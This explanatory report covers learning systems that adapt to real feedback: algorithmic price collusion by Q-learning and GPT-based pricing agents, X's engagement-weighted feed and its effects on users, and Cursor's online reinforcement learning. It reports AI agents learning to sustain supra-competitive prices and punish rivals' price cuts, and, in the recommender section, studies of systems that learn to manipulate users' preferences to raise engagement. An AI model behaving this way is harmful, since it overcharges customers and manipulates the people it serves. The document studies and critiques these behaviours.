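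The researchers measured success by the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The gain is 0 at competitive profits and 1 at monopoly profits. When both sellers charge 1.78, it is about 0.87.

In the main setting, with α = 0.15 and β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, the average gain over 1,000 sessions was 85%. Across a grid of 10,000 combinations of α and β, it ranged from 70% to 90%. Nearly all sessions settled, meaning that neither program's policy had changed for 100,000 periods. At the middle of the grid, this took 850,000 periods on average, or about eight years if the sellers changed prices every five minutes, though profits began to rise much earlier.

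The high prices depended on the programs weighing future losses and remembering past prices, which suggests that they were not simply a result of bad learning. When the researchers lowered the discount factor to 0.35, so that future losses hardly mattered, the profit gain dropped to 16%, and the coarse price grid alone could account for a gain of about 12%. Programs without memory of past prices, which cannot retaliate, also priced almost competitively. The gain fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

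To see what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues let a pair of programs settle on their prices, then forced one to cut its price for a single period. The other typically responded in the next period by cutting its own price from 1.78 to about 1.54. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lowered the discounted profit of the program that made it. After small cuts, both prices fell further than the original cut, which would not be expected if they were simply drifting back to a resting point. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts and then return to their earlier prices.

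### Do the programs punish, or have they just stopped looking?

Critics suspected that the programs kept prices high because they had never properly evaluated lower ones. Ordinary Q-learning updates only the entry for the price the program charged. The economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes also updated the entries for all the other prices, using the profit each would have earned. For sellers that care only about current profit, this brought prices down to the competitive level. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes a related finding that two exploring programs can become coupled. Each program's profit depends on both prices, so their estimation errors move together and can keep prices high without any threat. The paper also describes a proof that updating all entries together prevents this coupling.

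Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious* that the programs in Asker's study explore mechanically rather than at random. A program can explore mechanically if its table starts with very high values, because trying a price then lowers that price's value in the table and the program moves on to the next. Calvano and colleagues call high prices genuine collusion if retaliation sustains them, and spurious if the programs have failed to find a profitable cut. They maintain that random exploration produces genuine collusion.

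Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested this claim on 1,024 pairs of trained and then frozen Q-learners. They reproduced the original test, in which a one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. They then forced one program to raise its price, and in 960 pairs the other program responded by cutting its own, much as it had after a price cut. In 914 pairs, the two policies led back to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from all 225 states, so a return to the old prices is little evidence of what caused the disturbance.

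The strongest evidence against the punishment theory comes from longer pricing plans. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible response to each partner's frozen policy and found that it would earn 17.5% more on average. The gain was 10.4% in five pairs trained until they met the original stopping rule. If punishment deterred departures from the high price, no departure should be that profitable. The researchers attribute the missed profit to exploration ending before either program had tried the profitable sequences of prices.

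Finding such a plan requires full knowledge of the partner's policy, which no learning seller has. A rule that reacts to every change can also deter simple price cuts, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept. So the two teams agree on most of the facts. The audit shows that the original test was too narrow to establish full deterrence, though customers pay the high price in either case.

The explanation affects what a regulator could do. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different training runs with learning turned off, a price index on which 0 is competitive and 1 is monopoly fell from 0.67 to 0.13. The high prices depended on the programs having trained together, so a new competitor could disrupt them. But the disruption may not last. When Calvano and colleagues swapped partners and left learning on, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then mostly recovered in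 less than a tenth of the original learning time.

Another objection is that Q-learning may be a poor stand-in for real pricing software. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) found little evidence that firms use Q-learning widely. The survey also reports simulations in which high prices disappeared when the algorithms explored enough. In Calvano's simulations, by contrast, profits tended to be highest when exploration faded slowly. Whether exploration ever ends may matter more than how much the algorithms explore, since prices lock in once experimentation stops in the theoretical model of *Learning to Charge More* (2025).

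Learning algorithms other than Q-learning often reach competitive prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven standard ones against one another in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. One of the seven, UCB, favours actions whose payoff is still uncertain. After ten million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings without UCB had reached competitive prices, but two copies of UCB kept prices near the maximum. The type of market does not seem to explain the difference from Calvano's result, because Calvano's Q-learners still had a profit gain above 77% when the two products were perfect substitutes.

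The objection that pricing algorithms learn too slowly is weaker than it was in 2020. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes simulations in which a neural-network version of Q-learning reached high prices sooner than the table version, but with slightly lower profits. Language models need only a few hundred periods because they are already trained.

### German petrol stations

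Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the effect in a real market. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, and detailed price records covered the whole market. Nobody had published which stations bought the software, so the researchers looked for abrupt changes in pricing patterns associated with algorithms. Most of these changes happened around the time the software became widely available.

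Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because an owner might buy pricing software when local competition is already changing. The researchers therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations, since a national decision is less likely to reflect local conditions.

In a 2021 version of their paper, Assad and colleagues reported that margins rose after petrol stations adopted pricing software, but only at stations with local competitors. If the software had merely helped stations judge what drivers would pay, margins should also have risen at stations without competitors. In their 2020 working paper, they found that in places with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software, but were 28% higher when both did. The price of petrol rose by much less than 28%, because the margin is only part of the price.

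This is good evidence that the software weakened competition, though it cannot show how. The researchers inferred which stations had adopted the software and did not see its code. The software may have learned to avoid price cuts, or it may have matched rivals' prices so fast that price cuts no longer won customers. Clark and Ershov, who both worked on the study, wrote in a summary only that adoption "may have softened competition".

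### Language models that set prices

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices for both sellers in Calvano's market. The model's weights stayed fixed, so each agent could learn only from the text it received, which included the last 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Each agent's instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of coordination. The agents could communicate only through prices.

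Within 300 periods, prices were above the competitive level. They were higher when the instructions repeated the importance of profit than when they mentioned that lower prices usually sell more, but even with the second wording the average was 1.69. Telling agents to prefer earlier profits, which in theory makes collusion harder, had almost no effect. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit-focused wording. The average price was 1.79, roughly 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

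To test why prices were high, Fish and colleagues reset the simulations to early periods and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about either avoiding a price war or undercutting the competitor. Compared with the original run, the agent's next price was 0.039 higher on average after the price-war sentences and 0.038 lower after the undercutting ones. Replacing the notes also erased other information, but that can't explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects. Trying to avoid price wars therefore seems to be one cause of the high prices, though its effect was small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices.

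Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, asked whether the effect persists when sellers differ. They worked mostly with the open model DeepSeek-R1 and used instructions to make agents patient or short-sighted.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
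| One patient agent and one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between sellers brought prices down, but a difference in model size did not, because the smaller model tended to follow the larger one's price. The jump with three sellers shows that adding a competitor does not always help customers. These figures come from simplified markets that no sellers enter or leave, so they are better evidence about which conditions matter than about how much real prices would rise.

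The way a firm connects the model to the market can also affect prices. In experiments by Bichler and colleagues, agents that saw the raw price history, including the rival's prices, and set one price each period could keep prices high even when the products were identical. Agents that received summaries and chose a set of price probabilities every 25 periods moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. An inspector who tested only the model and its instructions could miss this difference. Agents can also reduce competition without setting prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose quantities of several goods divided the markets between them.

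### Chaos from known rules

All these sellers involve chance, either in their exploration or in the text a model generates. Take the chance away, and two learners can still be unpredictable. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, showed this for rock-paper-scissors. Each player has a probability for each move and adjusts it continuously by the rule

rate of change = current probability × (payoff of the move − average payoff).

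Moves that do better than average become more common. If Alice plays a lot of rock, paper becomes profitable for Bob, and once he shifts to paper, scissors becomes profitable for Alice. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to play each move a third of the time, but the players circle around it without getting closer.

The circling is regular when ties score zero for both players. When Sato and colleagues let one player gain 0.5 from a tie and the other lose 0.5, some of the paths became chaotic. In one set of runs, Alice started by playing rock half the time. Her path was chaotic if she started with paper at 4% and scissors at 46%, but regular if she started with 5% and 45%. There is a regular path arbitrarily close to any chaotic one.

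On a chaotic path, small differences grow exponentially, at an average rate of about 0.06 per unit of time in the most sensitive run. At that rate, an error of one part in a million in the starting probabilities grows as large as the probabilities themselves after roughly 220 time units. Measuring the starting probabilities a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast only to about 340 time units. A tester could therefore know both update rules exactly and still be unable to predict what either player will do much later.

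Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, asked how common this is. They generated random two-player games with 50 possible moves per player. Each player kept a score for every move and used the scores to set the probability of choosing each one. At every step, the players shrank the old scores by a fraction α and added the new payoffs. Their behaviour settled, cycled or became chaotic, depending on the game and on α.

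The players mostly settled into stable strategies when they forgot quickly and one player's gain was close to the other's loss, but chaos was typical when they had long memories and their payoffs were unrelated. Some chaotic paths varied in so many independent ways that no realistic amount of past data would be enough to forecast them. Galla and Farmer conjecture that certain games are unlearnable by any method, but their simulations cover only one family of learning rules. A follow-up, *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016), found that complex behaviour becomes more likely as players are added.

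*Coupled Replicator Equations* extends the rock-paper-scissors model to players with fading memories and still finds repeating cycles and chaos, so forgetting does not always stabilise learning. Both lines of work assume that each player knows how every move would have done, whereas a seller normally sees only the profit from the price it charged. The results prove that learning rules alone can produce chaos, but not that any particular market is chaotic.

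### When learners settle

A single learner in a fixed environment will usually settle if it explores enough and makes smaller updates over time. With several learners, whether they settle also depends on the kind of equilibrium. An equilibrium is strict if any player who changed action alone would do worse. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) reports that, for certain classes of learning rules, strict equilibria are the only ones that learners reliably return to after a small disturbance. Rock-paper-scissors has no strict equilibrium, because all the moves do equally well at its equilibrium.

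No learning rule removes the problem completely. According to the same paper, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no stable learning rule can lead to Nash equilibrium in every game if each player adjusts without using the other players' payoffs. This condition normally holds for competing firms, because they do not know each other's profits.

Learners can also settle because they stop experimenting, as Calvano's sellers did, but that doesn't make their behaviour predictable. The two programs in that study were identical and faced the same market, yet only 28% of sessions ended with both charging the same constant price. In another 37%, they ended at different constant prices, and in the rest their prices cycled. The outcome depended on the prices the programs tried at random early in each session.

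Learners that never settle may still have predictable average payoffs. Sato and colleagues note that in their zero-sum game, a player's long-run average payoff equals the Nash equilibrium payoff on every path, chaotic or regular. This is enough to forecast what a player will earn over thousands of rounds, but not to predict the next move.

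## X's For You feed: learning from clicks, replies and reading time

The For You feed on the social network X ranks posts from accounts a person follows and from strangers. It learns from whether people like a post, reply to it, or stop scrolling to read it. Platforms call these reactions engagement, and they are a form of implicit feedback. Pricing programs can learn from profit, which is what their owners want, but X has no direct measure of whether a post was worth someone's time, so the feed uses engagement as a proxy for what people value.

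### From hand-built features to a transformer

Twitter, now X, first published its ranking code in 2023. In a blog post that year, *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm*, its engineers described a neural network that took in thousands of features, which are input numbers that people had designed to describe a post, its author and the viewer. One feature estimated how likely the viewer was to interact with the author. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that the network predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

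A formula combined the predictions into one score. *How the X (Twitter) algorithm works* (Partridge, 2026) lists some of its weights: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 13.5 for a reply, and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with. Twitter soon changed the published file, and platforms often adjust such weights, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out.

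In January 2026 X published a different system. Its ranker is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models. It uses the viewer's past actions to predict what they will do with each new post. X (2026) states that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reported that the January code listed 15 predicted actions but left out their weights. A much larger release in August included the weights. By then the ranker was making about sixty predictions per post, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that traces the August code.

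To fill a feed, the system gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the viewer follows. Others are by strangers, and the system finds these with two networks. One represents the viewer as a list of numbers, the other does the same for each post, and the system picks the posts whose lists best match the viewer's. The ranker then scores each candidate separately, the top 50 move to the next stage, and 35 appear on the screen.

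Because the viewer's history is an input, an argument on X in the morning can change the feed that afternoon even if the network's weights stay fixed. A tester looking for behavioural drift would have to hold that history constant. The new design is also harder to inspect. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that preferences for some kinds of content are now stored in the trained model and can't be read as lines of code.

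### Scoring two posts

The score is a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities:

score = Σ weight × P(action)

The weights below come from two secondhand readings of the August code, *A Like Is Worth 0.5* and a Social Media Today article, which agree where they overlap. The probabilities are invented. Suppose a viewer could see two posts from accounts they follow. Post A is a photo of a rebuilt footbridge. Post B calls everyone who votes for the viewer's party a fool.

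| Action | Weight | Post A: prediction | Post A: points | Post B: prediction | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 2% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 6% | 0.300 |
| Repost | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Reading time | 0.004 per second | 5 seconds | 0.020 | 15 seconds | 0.060 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43 | 0.1% | −0.043 | 0.3% | −0.129 |
| Report | −234 | 0% | 0 | 0.01% | −0.023 |
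| **Score** | | | **0.147** | | **0.228** |

Post B ranks first, although the viewer is ten times as likely to like post A. If the ranker estimated the chance of a "not interested" tap on post B at 0.5% instead of 0.3%, post B's score would fall to 0.142 and post A would rank first. So the order can depend on how accurately the ranker estimates the chance of an action that the viewer takes on only a few posts in a thousand.

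The weights multiply the chance that this viewer will like or report the post, not the number of likes or reports it has already received. The popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes is therefore wrong, although the report weight (−234) is 468 times the size of the like weight (0.5). The report weight is large because reports are so rare that a small one would barely affect the order.

### The rules that people still set

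X's statement about hand-engineered features concerns what goes into the model. People still choose the weights, and according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5* they also set several rules that adjust the score:

- A post from an account the viewer does not follow keeps 75% of its score. So does a reply or repost from an account the viewer does follow.
- An author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%. Each further post halves the remaining distance to a floor of 25%.
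- One post by a little-known author can move up to about the fifteenth place. The author must have fewer than 1,000 followers, and the post fewer than 1,000 views.
- A variety rule lowers the chances of posts that closely resemble others in the feed.
- If the viewer and the author follow each other, the reply weight on the author's original posts is 20 instead of 5.

If post B came from a stranger, its score would fall to 0.171, still ahead of post A. If post A came from a friend, its 1% chance of a reply would add 0.200 to its score instead of 0.050, and its total would rise to 0.297, well ahead of post B. The viewer and the trained model stay the same in both cases.

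Filters also remove posts from blocked authors, posts containing muted words, and posts the viewer has already seen. A separate set of rules decides whether a post may appear at all. These rules are stricter for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, because hiding a harmless post by mistake matters more when the viewer follows its author.

### What a reply doesn't reveal

A person may reply to thank the author or to insult them, and both count as replies. Reading time is also ambiguous, since a person may pause on a post for a long time because they are interested, confused or have put their phone down.

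*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines how this ambiguity affects real feeds. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American X users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected each person's For You feed and the posts from accounts they followed. The researchers then compared the posts with each person's values, using a psychological scale of 19 values such as tolerance and dominance.

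Posts from accounts that users followed tended to fit their values, but the posts that the algorithm was more likely to promote tended to conflict with them. In an article republished by Stuff, the researchers say this is because people mostly like posts they agree with but often reply to posts they object to, and the ranker learns more from replies. Replies made up just 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). The promoted posts conflicted with Democrats' values more than four times as strongly as with Republicans', apparently because Democrats objected more to the posts they replied to.

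This study was observational, so something else that promoted posts have in common could explain part of the pattern. The researchers did not test the effect of changing the weight on replies, but X did make roughly that change. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, told users that angry replies had been causing people to see more "ragebait", and that in July 2026 X gave the reply prediction a "15x boost" for friends' posts. This seems to be the friends' rule in the list above, which adds 15 to a weight of 5 and so multiplies it by four, not 15. Bier also said that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. That figure comes only from X, but his statement that angry replies led to more ragebait supports the researchers' explanation. The change relies on people being friendlier to their friends, because the system still doesn't distinguish angry replies from approving ones.

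The ranker also gets no reactions to posts it doesn't show, so it tends to correct its overestimates but not its underestimates. Suppose someone has a 10% chance of liking a post about birds, but the ranker estimates 2%, and a post needs 5% to get into the feed. Bird posts never appear, so the viewer's reactions can't correct the estimate. If the ranker had overestimated the chance, bird posts would appear, the viewer would like fewer of them than predicted, and the estimate would fall.

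Exploration is the usual remedy, and the place reserved for little-known authors is a form of it. But X selects those posts by the size of their audience, so they may not be the posts the ranker is least certain about for a given viewer. The code also contains a mode, switched off by default, that picks exploratory posts according to the uncertainty in their like rates.

### When exposure and engagement raise each other

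What people see can also change how they react. Let x be the extra share of politics in someone's feed this week, in percentage points above the usual share. Let y be the extra chance, also in points, that the person replies to a political post. If more exposure makes replies more likely, and the ranker responds to replies with more exposure, then

y(this week) = a × x(this week)

x(next week) = b × y(this week)

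and therefore

x(next week) = ab × x(this week).

Suppose that following a quarrel gives people more to say about it, so that a is 0.1, and that b is 8. Then ab is 0.8. A busy news week that adds 10 points of politics leaves 8 extra points the next week, then 6.4, and less than 1 after eleven weeks. If b is 12 instead, ab is 1.2, and the same 10 points grow to more than 60 in ten weeks, unless a limit such as the variety rule holds them down. This is a performative shift. The extra replies that the ranker predicts do arrive, so checking its accuracy would reveal no problem.

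Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, modelled the person's interest directly. Each item has an interest score, and a higher score makes a click more likely. A click then raises the score a little, and ignoring the item lowers it. They call the system degenerate if interests move away from their starting point without limit. This can happen because any small preference or dislike tends to grow. If the chance of a click follows the standard logistic curve, for example, it is 50% at a score of 0 and 73% at a score of 1. At 1, the score therefore rises nearly three times as often as it falls, and at −1 the reverse is true.

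In their simulations, a recommender that knew the person's interests perfectly caused the fastest drift, so a more accurate ranker can make the drift worse. The best remedies were continual random exploration and a steadily growing supply of new items. But this result assumes that clicking always increases interest. Real people get bored, which would slow or reverse the drift.

None of this requires training to favour changing people. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied when it would in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They simulated a news recommender whose users' interests shifted with what they read, and whose satisfied users came back more often. Ordinary training to predict the next click treats the users as fixed, so it does not reward changing them. When the researchers added an outer loop that ran several recommenders side by side and repeatedly copied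 the settings of the best performers, some of the improvement in scores came from changes in the audience.

Platforms also have an outer loop. Milli and colleagues note that companies test competing rankers on groups of users and look for the one that best keeps people coming back. A ranker could win such a test by serving people's tastes or by changing them, and the company couldn't tell which from retention alone. Nobody has shown that a platform has selected a ranker that won by changing tastes.

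In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues trained recommenders by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a long series of recommendations. This objective rewards moving people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, and the recommenders did so with simulated users. When the researchers penalised shifts outside an allowed range, such as the changes expected without the system's influence, the recommenders avoided the manipulation and still produced engagement. However, somebody has to choose that range, and people will disagree about which changes of taste are acceptable.

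X's published score adds up predictions about a single encounter with a post and has no term for the viewer's future tastes. The closest it comes is the weight of 4 on following the author, because a follow changes what the viewer sees later. All three models used simulated people, so they show that this kind of drift can happen under certain rules. Experiments with real users are needed to find out whether it happens on real platforms.

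### What happened when researchers changed the feed

In February 2023 Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users rated the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. The researchers expressed the differences between the two feeds' ratings in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely the ratings of the chronological tweets varied.

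- The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents or those of the author (0.24 SD).
- Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD.
- Readers felt worse about the other side after reading the algorithm's tweets (0.17 SD).
- Asked whether they wanted to see such tweets, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall (0.06 SD) but rated its political tweets lower than the chronological ones (0.18 SD).

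In internal tests, Twitter had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed. So time spent, the proxy, did not match users' own judgement, at least about politics. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study captured a single moment.

In a later experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build feeds, researchers randomly assigned 2,000 people to different feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 US election. The engagement-based feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more afterwards, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. People given the engagement-based feed came to see their network as more hostile, but they did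 not post, like or share significantly differently. This is some evidence against a fast loop like the one derived above, at least among Bluesky's mostly left-leaning users.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days. Seeing fewer such posts made people about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about two points colder. Because the researchers randomly assigned volunteers to feeds, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of existing feeds. The study does not show how long the change lasted.

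By contrast, studies that Meta ran with academics during the 2020 election found that replacing the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones for up to three months had no significant effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Removing reshared posts or reducing content from like-minded sources also had no detectable effect.

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American X users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, chosen at random, for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised the share who called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable from 19.6% to 25.2%. It also made them 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Switching the algorithm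 off for people who had been using it changed none of the political attitudes measured.

The algorithm had led people to follow more conservative activists, and they kept following them. Even the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off would miss this lasting effect on whom people follow. This could explain why the results differ from Meta's, but Meta's platforms may also have less political effect than X. In addition, only about a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed, which they had to choose deliberately, and such people may react differently. Neither switch affected people's party loyalty or their dislike of the other party, which is consistent with the Meta results.

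### Ranking by something other than engagement

If engagement is a poor proxy, a platform could ask people what they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and keeping the ten they most wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost all of that improvement came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile ones, hostility fell without this narrowing. Neither version is a good guide to what a platform could do with millions of tweets, because each chose from only about twenty, half of which had already been selected for engagement.

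Asking people about their broad values avoids having to survey them on every post. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes controls that let people set how much weight their feed gives to values such as those in the study of 715 users. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, participants could use the controls to build feeds that reflected their values and differed substantially from their usual feeds. Epstein worries that such feeds could become echo chambers, a risk that Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* also reports.

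Bridging instead promotes posts that appeal across political divides. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankers on 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer, from before the 2024 election until early 2025. Some rankers promoted compassionate or thoughtful posts, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. Others added posts that defied party stereotypes, posts likely to appeal to both parties, or news from reliable sources.

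Averaged over all five rankers, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers compare this with an average rise of 0.6 points a year in the United States over recent decades. Only the ranker that also demoted outrage and the one that added news had a significant effect by themselves. The changes did not noticeably improve well-being, news knowledge or empathy for the other side.

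The less divisive feeds reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X, so making a feed less divisive doesn't necessarily reduce use. People reported a slightly worse experience, mainly with the rankers that added news or challenged stereotypes, possibly because these rankers replaced posts people valued. On Bluesky, by contrast, people whose feed limited extreme and very frequent posters enjoyed the platform more after the election than those with the engagement-based feed.

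### Change over years

The longest of these experiments lasted six months. Stray and colleagues think that was probably enough to capture the full effect on participants, because users tend to adjust to a new ranking within about three months. But a few thousand participants are too few to change what everyone else writes, so politicians, journalists and other authors kept posting for the ordinary algorithm. If a platform changed its ranking for everybody, authors might adapt, and the effect could grow over several years. Milli and colleagues similarly raise the possibility that the engagement-based feed has led people to write angrier posts. None of these experiments measured how authors adapt to a ranking.

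The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline for long-term change. It shows posts from accounts people follow, including accounts they found through the algorithm. Comparing the two feeds today doesn't measure any effect the algorithm has already had on which accounts people follow.

To measure change over years, X would have to keep a random group of new users off the algorithm from the start. Preferably, it would choose whole communities, so that authors and readers could adapt together. It would also have to keep the algorithm stable or record every change. Between 2023 and 2026, the reported weight on a reply fell from 13.5 to 5, and X raised it again for friends' posts. A transformer also replaced the model that predicts replies.

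## Cursor's coding assistant: retraining every few hours on what users keep

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI, and its makers have retrained two of its models on how programmers respond to them. Like X's feed, these models learn from implicit feedback. But a programmer who keeps code has to work with it afterwards, so keeping it is probably a better sign of approval than replying to a post. New versions also reach users within hours, which is unusually fast. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product has since become Grok Build. The company published its accounts of the retraining before either change.

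### When to suggest and when to stay silent

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. It runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. The model also has to learn when to show nothing, because wrong suggestions are distracting and the code on the screen sometimes doesn't contain enough information to predict the next edit.

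One solution is a separate filter, which the rival assistant GitHub Copilot used in 2022, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain. The filter was a small statistical model that hid any suggestion scoring below 15%. Its 11 inputs included the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. In 2025 the Cursor team instead used reinforcement learning to train Tab itself to make fewer suggestions that people reject.

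Their simplified example gives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive when p is above 25%, so the policy with the highest average reward shows a suggestion only above that threshold. In general, a reward of a for acceptance and a penalty of b for rejection put the threshold at b/(a + b). Rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 would raise it to 50%. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and possible jumps to other places in the code. Without an adjustment for size, completing a whole function would get the same reward as adding a bracket.

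### The policy gradient, and why it needs fresh data

Tab learned from these rewards by a policy gradient method. Such methods let a policy vary its actions at random, then make an action more likely if it earned a positive reward and less likely if it earned a negative one. Write π_θ(a | s) for the probability that a model with weights θ takes action a in situation s (here, the state of the user's code), R(s, a) for the reward, and J(θ) for the average reward. The policy gradient theorem states that

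∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) ∇ log π_θ(a | s)].

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights increases a quantity fastest. So ∇ log π_θ(a | s) is the direction that makes action a more likely. The formula multiplies this direction by the reward, then takes the average, written E, over the actions the policy takes. In Cursor's example, an accepted suggestion pushes the weights towards repeating it, a rejected one pushes them away a third as strongly, and making no suggestion has no direct effect. The engineers don't need a formula for how users decide, because they can observe whether each user pressed Tab.

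The average must be taken over actions drawn from the policy being updated. Data collected this way are called on-policy. Suppose that in some common situation Tab can show suggestion A, which has an average reward of 0.3, or suggestion B, which has an average reward of 0.2. The current version shows each half the time, but the data come from an older version that showed A 20% of the time and B 80%. If the weight being trained is the log-odds of showing A, the gradient term is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B.

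- With fresh data, the update is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.025, which favours A.
- With the old data, it is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.05, which favours B.

The old data push the model towards the worse suggestion because that suggestion appears in them more often. If engineers have recorded the old version's probabilities, they can correct for this by giving more weight to the actions it took too rarely, though the correction gets noisier as the two versions become less similar. Jackson and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the problem when they write that the method only works with on-policy data.

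Cursor avoided the problem by releasing each new checkpoint to users and collecting their reactions to it before the next update. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from showing fewer suggestions that users would have rejected, which was the aim. The accept rate doesn't measure whether the accepted code was correct.

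*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how Microsoft's engineers trained a new Copilot model with rewards from an AI grader rather than from users. The grader marked outputs as pass or fail, and the model could return an empty output to make no suggestion. The engineers tested the model on users later, through A/B tests, which give different versions to randomly chosen groups. In the final comparison, dismissed suggestions per user were 10.06% lower with a new model and changes to the editor, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

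In another test, the engineers kept the model the same but stopped the editor from showing ignored suggestions again. Dismissals fell by 22.40%. The number of dismissals therefore depends partly on the editor, and training on it could penalize the model for the editor's faults.

### What silence hides

An assistant that stays silent gets a reward of zero whether or not the user wanted help. It can't observe whether help was needed, just as X's ranker got no reactions to the bird posts it never showed. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem selective feedback.

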